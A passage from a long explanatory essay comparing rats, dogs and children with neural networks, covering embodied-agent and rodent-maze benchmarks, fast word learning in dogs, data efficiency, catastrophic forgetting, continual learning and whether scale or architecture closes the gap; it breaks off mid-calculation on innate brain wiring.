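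The models passed some of the tests in levels 1 and 2 and an occasional one in levels 5, 6 and 8. They matched the ten best competition agents in levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, but only because both groups passed very few tests there. The children did better in every level. The middle half of the children's scores overlapped with the models' scores only in levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, where the models scored very low. Showing the models a worked example before the first three levels made no consistent difference.

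These results probably understate the models' cognitive abilities. The models often lined up almost correctly with the food and just missed it. A model that turned right round in a single move received no image of what lay to its side, so it could overlook food there. The children steered continuously and could learn from one test to the next, whereas the models started each test afresh. A model that has trouble hitting a ball in plain view will also have trouble reaching one behind a wall, even if it has kept track of where the ball is. All three models are more than two years old, and other tests provide more recent evidence.

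### Rodent experiments in typed characters

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine rodent experiments into text, which removes most of the steering problem. Five are mazes. In the water maze, a mouse or rat swims until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and learns the platform's position from landmarks around the pool. In the Barnes maze, it looks for one escape hole among decoys. The other three are shaped like a T, a star and a wheel with eight arms, four of which contain food.

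The remaining four tests are a box with levers, two chambers of which one has previously been paired with rewards, a memory test and a shuttle box. In the memory test, the animal sees a stimulus, waits, and then has to choose a different one. In the shuttle box, which has two compartments, a signal warns of a shock that the animal can avoid by crossing to the other side in time.

A language model gets each maze as a grid of typed characters, with hash signs for walls, dots or similar marks for open floor, and an arrow for its own position and direction. It can go forward, turn left, turn right or stay, and can submit up to eight moves at once. It then gets a new grid and a record of any reward. It has access to its last five exchanges and can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

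The instructions don't explain the individual tasks, but they tell the model that it is in a behavioural experiment and advise it to repeat actions that bring a positive reward and change those that bring a negative one. This advice is roughly Thorndike's law of effect.

Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves and tested no rodents. Many of the curves record measures such as swim length or number of errors, and the figures are estimates of the share of trials that would have counted as successes by the end of training. Bugaud warns that they are only order-of-magnitude reference points. For example, the 70 per cent for the shuttle box comes from rats that exercised regularly, while rats without exercise managed about 53 per cent. The average over the nine tasks is 78.9 per cent.

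In the results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.7 per cent. Three other leading commercial models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 81 and 83 per cent. The best model with public parameters, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored 68.0 per cent, and random moves scored 38.0 per cent. The radial maze separated the models most clearly. No model with public parameters solved it in more than 10 per cent of trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved it every time, compared with an estimated 70 per cent for rodents.

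The lead over the rodents is less secure than it looks. The commercial models had only ten trials per task with each of three ways of drawing the grid (GPT-4.1 had only three), and Bugaud counted the best-scoring drawing for each task. Scored this way, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 78 of 90 trials, while the rodent estimate is equivalent to 71. Picking the best of three also inflates scores. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent on all three drawings would average about 63 per cent. Bugaud reports that scores fall by roughly 5 to 15 points if only the overhead map counts, which could put Claude Opus 4.7 above or below the rodents.

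The water maze is also much easier as text, because the grid shows the "hidden" platform as a symbol. A simple program that looked for the symbol and took the shortest path to it never failed. The goal in the star maze is also visible, so success in either task is not evidence of spatial memory.

In the shuttle box, a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters avoided the shock in 95 per cent of trials, while most of the leading commercial models did so in only 10 to 40 per cent. Bugaud suggests that the commercial models are more cautious about acting early, which is a serious disadvantage when a trial lasts only 50 steps. A much simpler program, which stores the value of each action in a table, scored 100 per cent in the shuttle box and 98 per cent with the levers, but 0 in the spatial mazes.

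The best of the advanced language models solved a maze that calls for memory but did badly in the shuttle box, where a learned link from the signal to crossing is enough. The table of values mastered the shuttle box completely. If advanced language models were essentially stimulus-response learners, they should have done best at that task.

### The sofa and the soap

More recent models have also controlled simulated bodies. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the Embodied Agent Arena, which tests ten models that accept both text and pictures on 1,000 cases, mostly taken from existing tests.

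In 157 of the cases, the model has to plan and carry out a task such as a household chore or a simple science experiment, using commands the simulator provides. OpenAI's Astra completed 126 of them and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 110. The three models with public parameters each completed between 30 and 49. There were only 15 tasks that none of the ten models completed, and eight of these required the model to make a simulated body sit down.

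Controlling a robot arm was harder. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, completing 47.8 per cent of 182 tasks, such as putting objects in place or fitting a peg into a hole. Astra, the best planner, completed 41.8 per cent.

In many of the failures, the model gives a sensible command that doesn't bring about the state the task requires, and the model may not notice. In one task, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model each walked a body to a couch, gave the command to sit, declared that they were seated and stopped. The simulator's check showed that neither was seated. In another task, the DeepSeek model moved a gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of its target above a ball, but four later checks showed that the gripper was not holding the ball.

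Long tasks give such errors more chances to occur. In one set of tests, a model must use a robot arm to reach five goals in a row, each starting from where the previous one ended. Five of the models reached the first goal in seven or eight of their ten attempts, but reached the third in between zero and seven. Faulty code was only part of the problem. In 65 attempts, some of a model's code failed to run. The model later got code to run in 62 of these, but it reached all five goals in only three.

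The models sometimes use feedback well. One task was to put clean soap in the basin of a bathtub. The DeepSeek model put it in "Bathtub", which the simulator treats as a different place from "BathtubBasin", and left it there. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, but then picked the soap up again and put it in the right place. It changed its action because the first one had not achieved the goal, and a fixed link from the instruction to a command would not have produced that change.

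A body probably makes such failures easier to notice. Sutton's squirrel feels at once whether the branch holds, while these models get a picture or some text after each round of commands. The models also have trouble telling their own movement from that of other things, which any animal that walks about has to do all the time. When the camera stayed still, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both detected all 50 cases in which an object had moved. When the camera's view also changed a lot, Astra missed 26 and Gemini 4 Argon missed 37.

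Robots outside the laboratory do best at narrow jobs in settings that engineers have prepared for. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and warehouse robots move shelves and parcels. But robots still have difficulty handling varied objects in an ordinary home, as the BBC's report on ironing and dishwashers showed.

### Judging scenes as people do

A model could know how objects behave and still control a body badly, so its judgement is also worth testing alone. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models with 258 experiments on human common sense, taken from 100 published papers. In those on physical common sense, a participant looks at a scene and makes a judgement about it. The results, published in September, are given as R², which measures how closely a model's average answers rise and fall with people's. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relation.

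Gemini 3.1 Pro resembled people least in physical reasoning, where its average R² was 0.33 for experiments with still images and 0.24 for those with video. Wu and colleagues also compared one half of the human participants with the other, and across all topics R² was 0.95 for images and 0.92 for video.

CogGym measures how closely a model's answers match people's, so a model could score low by being right where people are wrong. Wu and colleagues doubt that this explains much. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people were right 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The model also tended to be more human-like in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to people's. But 11 experiments are too few to settle the question for physical reasoning. Cats also cannot take these tests, so the results show that the model's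 judgements about physical scenes differ from people's, but not that they are worse than an animal's.

### What a pass or a failure proves

Language models have been trained on textbook descriptions of apparatus such as radial mazes and shuttle boxes. A model that recognises the apparatus may use those descriptions to produce the expected response, whereas a rat has to learn the task during the experiment. Wu and colleagues tested for a similar kind of recognition by giving models the materials of an experiment and asking for the title of the original paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases. Its answers in the experiments were not significantly more human-like when the title it gave was closer to the correct one.

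This is reassuring about CogGym, but less so about CheeseBench, where recognising the maze reveals most of the solution. Changing the rules would be a better safeguard. If fresh food appeared only in radial-maze arms the animal had already visited, a model that relied on the textbook version would do badly until it learned the new rule. Even under the usual rule, a model has to keep track of which arms it has visited, so it can't succeed just by recalling the rule.

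Presenting a maze as text also spares a model much of the work an animal has to do. A rat has to pick out walls and openings from what it sees, smells and feels, and it never sees the whole maze from above. A typed grid gives the model the full layout, and the model moves by writing a single word. When Bugaud gave pictures of the mazes to the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, its score fell from 64.7 to 50.2 per cent. Bugaud blames the poor quality of the pictures, but rats also have to cope with poor light and cluttered views. The smaller Qwen model's score varied between 20 and 57 per cent depending on details of the set-up, such as how many moves it made at a time and how much of its history it could see.

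Animals and machines can both fail tests for reasons unrelated to understanding. A rat may be frightened of the apparatus or not hungry enough to try. Voudouris and colleagues mention that even adult humans sometimes avoid a trap on top of a tube, although they know that food doesn't fall upwards. GPT-4.1 failed every trial in CheeseBench's radial maze, but it mostly stayed where it was, so the result is weak evidence about its memory.

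The fairest comparison would put animals and machines through the same test. None of these studies did so, and the rodent figures come from other laboratories that measured success differently. A shared test may be feasible with some species, since chimpanzees have already learned to search for hidden fruit in a virtual landscape. For rats, it might be easier to build a small robot and send it through a real maze.

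### Less than a rat?

LeCun's claim that no robot understands the physical world nearly as well as a rat is plausible if understanding includes being able to act on it. A rat can run through an unfamiliar building, climb over obstacles and recover when it slips. The best model in the Embodied Agent Arena completed fewer than half of its tasks with a simulated arm, and real homes are harder than simulators.

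The claim is much weaker when applied to what machines can represent. Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of the arms of a maze at least as well as rodents are estimated to, and in 2019 small networks trained only by reward already passed some tests of object permanence. Astra completed four-fifths of its planning tasks, many of which require knowledge of kitchens and bathrooms that rats don't have.

Today's models therefore can't be ranked simply above or below rats. The models contain far more facts about objects, but a rat is much better at connecting what it knows with a constant stream of sensation and movement. Developers of world models trained on video hope to close that gap, which is one of perception and control. The claim that neural networks learn only stimulus-response links doesn't describe it well. The models that walked a body to the couch had a goal and a reasonable plan for reaching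 it, but they stopped because they wrongly classified themselves as seated.

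## Learning from few examples and throughout life: dogs, children and networks

People often say that animals learn from a handful of examples, whereas networks need large amounts of data. Dogs are a good test case because a few of them learn the names of objects, as children do. A name is arbitrary, so a dog can't tell from the sound which toy it refers to, and researchers can count how often the dog has heard it.

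### Rico and Chaser

*Word Learning in a Domestic Dog* (Kaminski, Call and Fischer, 2004) describes Rico, a border collie who knew the names of more than 200 items. When his owner asked for familiar items from another room, Rico brought the right one in 37 of 40 trials. The researchers then put an unfamiliar item among seven familiar ones. The owner asked for one or two of the familiar items, then used a word Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new item in 7 of 10 sessions, and four weeks later he could still pick out some of these items by name.

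The researchers called this fast mapping, which means forming a rough idea of what a word refers to after hearing it once. Ellen Markman and Maxim Abelev objected that Rico might simply like new things. *Habits as learning enhancers* considers this objection refuted because dogs in later experiments could ignore new items.

A more serious problem is that a dog can choose by elimination without learning the new word. Rico only had to notice that the word named none of the seven familiar items. Fugazza, Andics and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid learning of object names in dogs*, point out that even the test four weeks later had this weakness. The item lay among some whose names Rico knew and others that were completely new to him, so he could rule out both sorts and take the one that had recently earned him a reward.

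A better test makes the dog choose between two items that are equally new. Bailey, the dog in *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier*, succeeded at elimination but failed this test. Fugazza's group gave it to two other dogs, Whisky and Vicky Nina. Whisky chose the new toy by elimination in all 40 trials, but when she had to choose between two of these toys, she brought the right one in only 8 of 20. After her owner had named each toy four times while playing with her, she chose correctly in 17 of 24 trials. Vicky Nina got 15 of 20 right after play and 12 of 20 after elimination. Their memory of the names lasted at least two minutes but tended to fade within an hour.

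Chaser, another border collie, had the largest vocabulary on record. Pilley and Reid (2010) taught her the names of 1,022 objects in three years of intensive training. When they combined three of the names with three commands, such as to take an object or touch it with a paw, Chaser carried out the right action on the right object. If each name had only triggered fetching, she would have fetched the object whatever the command.

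### Overheard names and toys for pulling

In January 2026 Shany Dror and colleagues reported in *Science* that some dogs learn names by overhearing people. According to *How dogs learn by overhearing*, a press release from Vienna's veterinary university, they tested ten dogs that already knew many toy names. Sometimes the owner named two new toys while playing with the dog, and at other times the owner discussed two new toys with another person and ignored the dog. The dogs had only eight minutes' exposure to each name, spread over several short sessions.

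Seven of the ten dogs learned the toys' names both from direct naming and from overhearing. On the first test trials, the dogs were right 80 per cent of the time after direct naming and 100 per cent after overhearing. Both toys were equally new, so a preference for novelty could not explain the correct choices. The researchers also tried the overhearing procedure with ten ordinary dogs. The Debrief's *Some "Gifted" Dogs Learn Words by Overhearing Conversations* reports that some of these favoured the new toys, but none reliably learned the names.

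This is good evidence against a pure stimulus-response account of the gifted dogs. The dog did not fetch anything while the people talked, so a reward could not have strengthened the act of fetching. The dog must have linked the sound to the toy, then combined that link with its existing habit of fetching what its owner names.

In another experiment, owners showed their dog a toy, hid it in a bucket and only then said its name while looking at the bucket. Most of the dogs learned these names too, and still knew them two weeks later. The researchers think the dogs used social cues such as the owner's gaze. But the dogs may simply have linked the toy with the name, since many animals can associate two events a few seconds apart. Juliane Kaminski, who studied Rico, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*These clever dogs rival toddlers when it comes to learning words*, 2026) that "word learning" in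 the linguistic sense seemed too strong a term. She accepts that the dogs learned labels without anyone directing them to the objects.

A 2025 experiment by Claudia Fugazza and colleagues tested whether dogs can extend a name to objects that look different. Owners spent four weeks teaching ten dogs to respond to the word "pulls" for tug toys and "throws" for fetch toys. The researchers had assigned the toys to the two groups at random, so the dogs could not tell the groups apart by appearance. The owners then played with new toys for a week, tugging some and throwing others, without using either word. Scientific American's *Some Dogs Can Learn Categories like Human Toddlers Do* reports that seven dogs completed the experiment and chose a correct new toy about two-thirds of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. The American Kennel Club gives the average as 31 of 48 trials.

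The dogs had never heard "pull" in connection with the new toys. They may have linked the word to tugging and tugging to each toy. Those two associations would not require an abstract concept of function, but even this chain goes beyond a stimulus-response link. It is a form of latent learning, because the dogs learned during play what each toy was for and used that knowledge a week later to answer a request.

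### Most dogs can't do this

Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2023, *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*) searched social media and the press for five years and confirmed only 41 dogs with a vocabulary of toy names. The dogs knew 29 names on average when tested, and 23 of the 41 were border collies. Three-quarters of the owners who answered a questionnaire had not set out to teach the names. They began teaching more only after noticing that their dog had picked up several during play.

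Training rarely gives dogs the ability to learn object names. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, Fugazza, Dror and colleagues (2021) had owners spend up to three months teaching two toy names to 34 ordinary dogs. Only one dog learned them, although 18 of the 34 were border collies. All six dogs that already had a vocabulary learned the two names and many others. Ordinary dogs may still have some ability to learn names. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog* tested 20 ordinary dogs that, according to their owners, knew a few. As a group they did slightly better than chance, but only one dog was reliably right.

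Nobody knows what makes the gifted dogs different. Kaminski's work suggests that they are more curious and focused, but she can't tell whether that is the cause or the result of their experience with names. *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* (2026) found no difference between the two groups in their interest in new toys.

Most dogs lack the ability to learn a name from a few uses. They have the same kind of brain as the dogs that have it, with about two billion neurons, and most of them readily learn commands such as "sit". The ability is therefore weak evidence of how dogs as a species compare with networks.

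### Children and new words

Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett made fast mapping famous in 1978. They had a teacher show three- and four-year-olds two trays, one blue and one olive green, and ask for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". A week later, many of the children remembered something about the word, such as that it was a colour, but few knew exactly what it meant.

Children, too, can choose correctly without learning the word. Fugazza's group cites an experiment in which children aged two to four heard new words in elimination tasks, and fewer than half had learned them when tested. Children can also learn words by overhearing them, as gifted dogs can, from about 18 months. But children go on to learn thousands of words, and they can soon learn a word from an explanation made up of other words, which no experiment has shown a dog doing.

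Ordinary neural networks did badly at elimination when Kanishk Gandhi and Brenden Lake tested them in 2020. Given a new input, the networks tended to choose a familiar output, the opposite of what Rico did. They had learned to avoid unfamiliar outputs because training only lowers the probability of an output that is never the right answer. Language models can overcome this problem by using information in their input.

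### How much data, and how fast?

Learning speed can mean either how much data it takes to train a learner from scratch or how quickly a trained learner picks up something new. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning about objects and movement, so those 20 hours are a measure of only the second.

Humans learn from far less language than neural networks do. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, about 74,000 times the human figure. Patel's ratio of nearly a million would require about 200 trillion. Young children manage with much less than adults. *AI Learning Efficiency* arrives at 105 million words by the age of four, but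 only by assuming that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day, which its author calls ludicrously high.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in one way, because a language model also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and the contents of a large library. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by the age of 13. In tests of grammar and other language skills, the best entries that year beat some models trained on trillions of words. They were far less useful than a modern chatbot, so most of the extra text apparently adds knowledge and general problem-solving ability.

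Once trained, language models learn quickly from their input. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-3 an invented word with its definition and a sentence that used it. They then gave it only the definitions of five other invented words, and it used all five plausibly. When it was told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes". In another task, GPT-3 had to remove stray punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word. It succeeded 8 per cent of the time with no examples, 45 per cent with one, and 67 per cent with as many as fitted in its input.

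The table sets the two quantities side by side. The child's figure uses Patel's 2,000 words an hour.

| Learner | Earlier experience | What it took to learn a new word |
|---|---|---|
| Whisky, a gifted border collie | four years of family life | four uses during play |
| Child of three or four | roughly 30 million words | one or two uses, for a partial meaning |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | one definition |

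In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), Wentao Wang and colleagues showed that fast learning doesn't always need so much earlier data. They trained small networks on about as much speech as a child hears, repeatedly showing them a few sentences containing an unfamiliar word and having them produce another sentence that used it. The networks became about as good at learning words from a few uses as a language model trained on far more text.

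A model can also learn much more than a word. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material and presumably used both the explanations of grammar and the translated examples. But Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that such models get nearly all the benefit from the examples and very little from the explanations.

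Patel argues that even trained models learn slowly, since developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new professional skill, while an educated person can learn a programming language without such help. This is a fair point about skills that have to be reliable, but it concerns further training, which changes the model's parameters. It doesn't contradict the evidence that models learn quickly from their input.

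### A four-year-old against the internet

LeCun's comparison of a child's vision with an LLM's text reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Patel's. If the child has received as much data as the model, there is nothing remarkable about how little data the child needs. LeCun's current figures give

text: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

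and he rounds both to 100 terabytes. The 16,000 hours allow for 11 waking hours a day, and the comparison treats a byte of vision as equal to a byte of text.

LeCun's figure for how much data the optic nerves carry each second has varied widely. In early 2024 he used 20 megabytes a second and a smaller body of text, and the child received about 50 times as much data as the text contained. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using one megabyte, which gives the child 58 terabytes in total. The current figure is reasonable. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 megabytes. Two eyes would send at most 2.5 megabytes a second, and less if we allow for the large overlap between what they see.

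The assumption that a byte of visual data is comparable to a byte of text is harder to defend. A child may spend an hour in a room where hardly anything changes, so most of what the eyes send is repetition. Text is redundant too. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per letter, although computers usually store a letter in eight. By that measure, the 60 terabytes of text shrink to about 7.5. Nobody knows how much the visual data would shrink if repetition were removed. If they shrank tenfold, the child and the model would still have received roughly equal amounts, but if they shrank a thousandfold, the child would have received far less.

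According to The Next Web, LeCun answers that video is dense with information about how the world works. Some redundancy is useful. A rolling ball looks much the same from one moment to the next, and this regularity makes the video easy to compress, but it is also what a child has to learn about moving objects.

Patel has a stronger objection to counting sensory data. People who have been blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 115 terabytes, yet they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. They learn about objects through touch, sound and their own movement, so most of the visual data can't be essential. What a child does may matter more than how much it sees. LeCun himself told Manyika that eight-month-old babies in high chairs systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall. By doing this, a baby gets the observations it needs, whereas a network in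 its first stage of training learns only from the text it is given.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network can learn from a child's experience. They trained one on 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with what people said at the time. When given a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings, the network chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It was much less accurate with pictures of objects from elsewhere. So a network can learn some word meanings from about one per cent of a small child's waking hours, but a two-year-old uses words far more flexibly.

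### What evolution had already done

Another reply to all these comparisons is that evolution is part of an animal's training, which therefore started hundreds of millions of years before its birth. A newborn's brain is already organised, while a network normally starts from random parameters. On this view, comparing a child with an untrained network is like comparing a trained model with an untrained one.

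Patel answers that the genome, which he puts at three gigabytes, is too small to hold the result of such training. The true figure is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, since each of its roughly three billion letters carries two bits. A network with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes when each is rounded to four bits. The genome therefore can't store that many parameters one by one, but it can specify rules for wiring a brain and determine what a young animal pays attention to.

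Chicks kept track of a hidden object when they were only a few days old, so they can't have needed anything like 16,000 hours of vision to learn that objects continue to exist. This suggests that a child's understanding of objects may depend less on the volume of its visual data than LeCun supposes.

Inheritance explains less about words. Rico and Chaser could not have inherited the names of toys, and evolution has not prepared children for any particular language, though it may have prepared them to learn names quickly. Earlier learning also helps. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game with recognizable ladders, keys and monsters. Players finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised these objects, the same game took more than 20 minutes. People seem to learn new tasks fast largely because they can usually build on what they have already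 learned, as a trained network can.

### Why a deployed model stops learning

Developers normally stop changing a language model's parameters when they release it, partly for practical reasons. Millions of people share the same parameters, and running a separate version for each user would cost far more. Developers also test a model before release, and any later change could alter the behaviour they tested. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, that learned from its conversations, and within a day users had taught it to write racist abuse.

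Another reason is technical. Training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because different tasks use the same weights. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this forgetting in 1989 in a network that lost its ability to add one to other numbers while learning to add two.

The delta rule shows how this happens. Suppose a network learns that a light in a certain room means food. The light and the room are always present together, so each gets a weight of 0.5, and together they correctly predict 1. The network then learns that a tone in the same room means no food. At first the room's weight makes it predict 0.5 when the correct answer is 0. Training removes the error by lowering both active weights equally, to −0.25 for the tone and 0.25 for the room. The light in the room now predicts only 0.75, although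 nothing has suggested that the light means less food.

If the two kinds of trial had alternated from the start, the network would have learned weights that work for both: 2/3 for the light, 1/3 for the room and −1/3 for the tone. This is why engineers mix old examples with new ones when they retrain a model. The hippocampus may do something similar through replay.

Animals also forget, but seldom as destructively as neural networks. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2021) taught six gifted dogs 12 new object names in a week. They tested the dogs one and two months later, with no practice in between, and the dogs typically remembered the names.

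### Notes, long inputs and retraining

Developers get around fixed parameters in several ways. The simplest is to keep everything relevant in the model's input, which in many current models can hold a million tokens. This works immediately, without training, but it takes more computation as the input grows, and whatever the model learned disappears with the input. Whisky's fading memory of new names was a milder form of the same problem.

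An agent can also write notes to a file and reread them later, or search a store of past conversations. A note can record that a customer prefers short replies or that a certain program crashes on Tuesdays. Notes are less good for recording skills. A person can read a page about riding a bicycle every morning and still fall off, and a model that has to reread its notes on an unfamiliar craft may have much the same problem. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a proper episodic memory, a lasting record of particular experiences, among three important differences between current models and the brain.

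Periodic retraining does change the parameters. Developers collect new text and examples of successful work, mix them with older material and release an updated model. Every copy then benefits, whereas each dog has to learn "ball" for itself. But months may pass between an experience and the release that reflects it, and most of what happens in individual conversations never affects a release.

### Continual learning

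Continual learning is the attempt to train a network on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. An early method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, estimates how important each weight is to earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. This reduces forgetting, but as more weights become hard to change, the network has less capacity to learn new tasks.

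In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting in a language model by giving it a large set of memory slots and updating only those most specific to the new facts it was learning. Ordinary retraining on those facts cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89 per cent, while their method taught the facts equally well and cut the score by 11 per cent.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, January 2026) describes a way to turn in-context learning into lasting learning by using the same model as both teacher and pupil. Only the teacher has a worked example in its input. The pupil attempts the task, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its predictions at each step closer to the teacher's. Because the pupil learns from its own attempts, its parameters need to change less than they would if it imitated someone else's text,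 so it forgets less. A single model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. Ordinary training on the same examples taught the new skills less well and caused much more forgetting.

These results show that adjusting weights by gradient descent does not have to cause forgetting. But they cover only a few skills or a batch of facts, and the researchers chose what the model should learn and when. A dog that overhears its owners talking about a toy has to pick out the toy's name from a day's speech on its own and remember it along with the hundreds of names it already knows.

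## Whether larger networks or added organisation close the gap

Some researchers expect a large enough network to remember things as a gifted dog does, while others think networks need a new part, such as a separate memory. A fair comparison would change only the size or only the organisation of a network, and keep the data, training method and test the same. Companies' successive models usually don't allow this comparison because they differ in several of these respects at once.

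An experimenter comparing networks of different sizes can't hold both training data and computation constant, because a larger network needs more computation for each example. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much computation as the company had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion. They trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text, and it did better than Gopher on most tests.

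### Size alone

The most systematic experiments on size measure how badly language models predict text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on the same collection of web pages. When data was plentiful, the loss L fell with the number of parameters N roughly as

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, and increasing them tenfold lowered it by 16 per cent. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But the researchers only varied the proportions of a single design, so this result doesn't show that size matters more than organisation.

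A lower loss doesn't show what a network can do. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, all trained on the same amount and mixture of text. Given some worked examples, the version with 175 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly every time, though it had no special part for arithmetic. The next largest, with 13 billion, was right only about half the time.

Larger networks can also improve how a simulated body moves. In 2025 Kevin Wang and colleagues trained agents to reach given positions, without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, and one with 16 layers walked upright. With 256 layers, a humanoid learned to vault over a wall in a maze. But these networks also had shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, and very deep networks are hard to train without them.

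Making networks larger has done little to improve latent learning of the "Who taught Aristotle?" kind. Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse even in the largest version of GPT-3, but much smaller networks answered most reversed questions once the experimenters' software had retrieved the right document for them from an added memory.

### Algorithms, data and computing power

The history of AI offers a rougher comparison. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 sets of test questions. They then assumed that

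C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the training recipe. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

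Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so better recipes account for a little over half of the progress. The estimate is very uncertain because k differed between the three generations, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. A recipe also includes the training data, and cleaner text raises b without changing the network's structure.

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. His former co-author McCandlish, also at Anthropic, agrees that much of the recent gain came from algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer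 than 10²⁶ operations to train.

"Algorithms" here includes reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. That loss measures how well the model predicted text before reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that combines many tests. The article gives similar figures for OpenAI's models.

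| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher. The o1 and o3 models, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published enough about these models for a strict comparison. The balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning has also shifted since. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3.

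Reinforcement learning and better data change a network's training, but they don't give it a separate memory or a world model. Progress through "algorithms" is therefore weak evidence that networks need such parts.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of structure by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and must store everything it will need later in a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look directly at every earlier token in its input. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Later refinements to the transformer mostly reduced computation by less than a factor of two each, and their benefit didn't grow with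 scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the models of 2023 and could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, including a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to transformers. Their largest network had only 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. But the 2020 experiments by Kaplan's group suggest why the advantage grows. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers, but stopped improving after roughly 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving with more context.

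Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that an innovation of this kind may be useless or even harmful in a small network, so rejecting a proposed addition after testing it only at a small scale is risky. Judging how much size contributes without specifying the design is equally risky, since extra computation improved performance much less with an LSTM.

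### Wiring that comes before learning

Zador thinks that networks lack the wiring with which animals are born. His argument starts from a calculation. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so it takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, to specify which neuron a synapse connects to. With at least 1,000 synapses per neuron, a complete list would take

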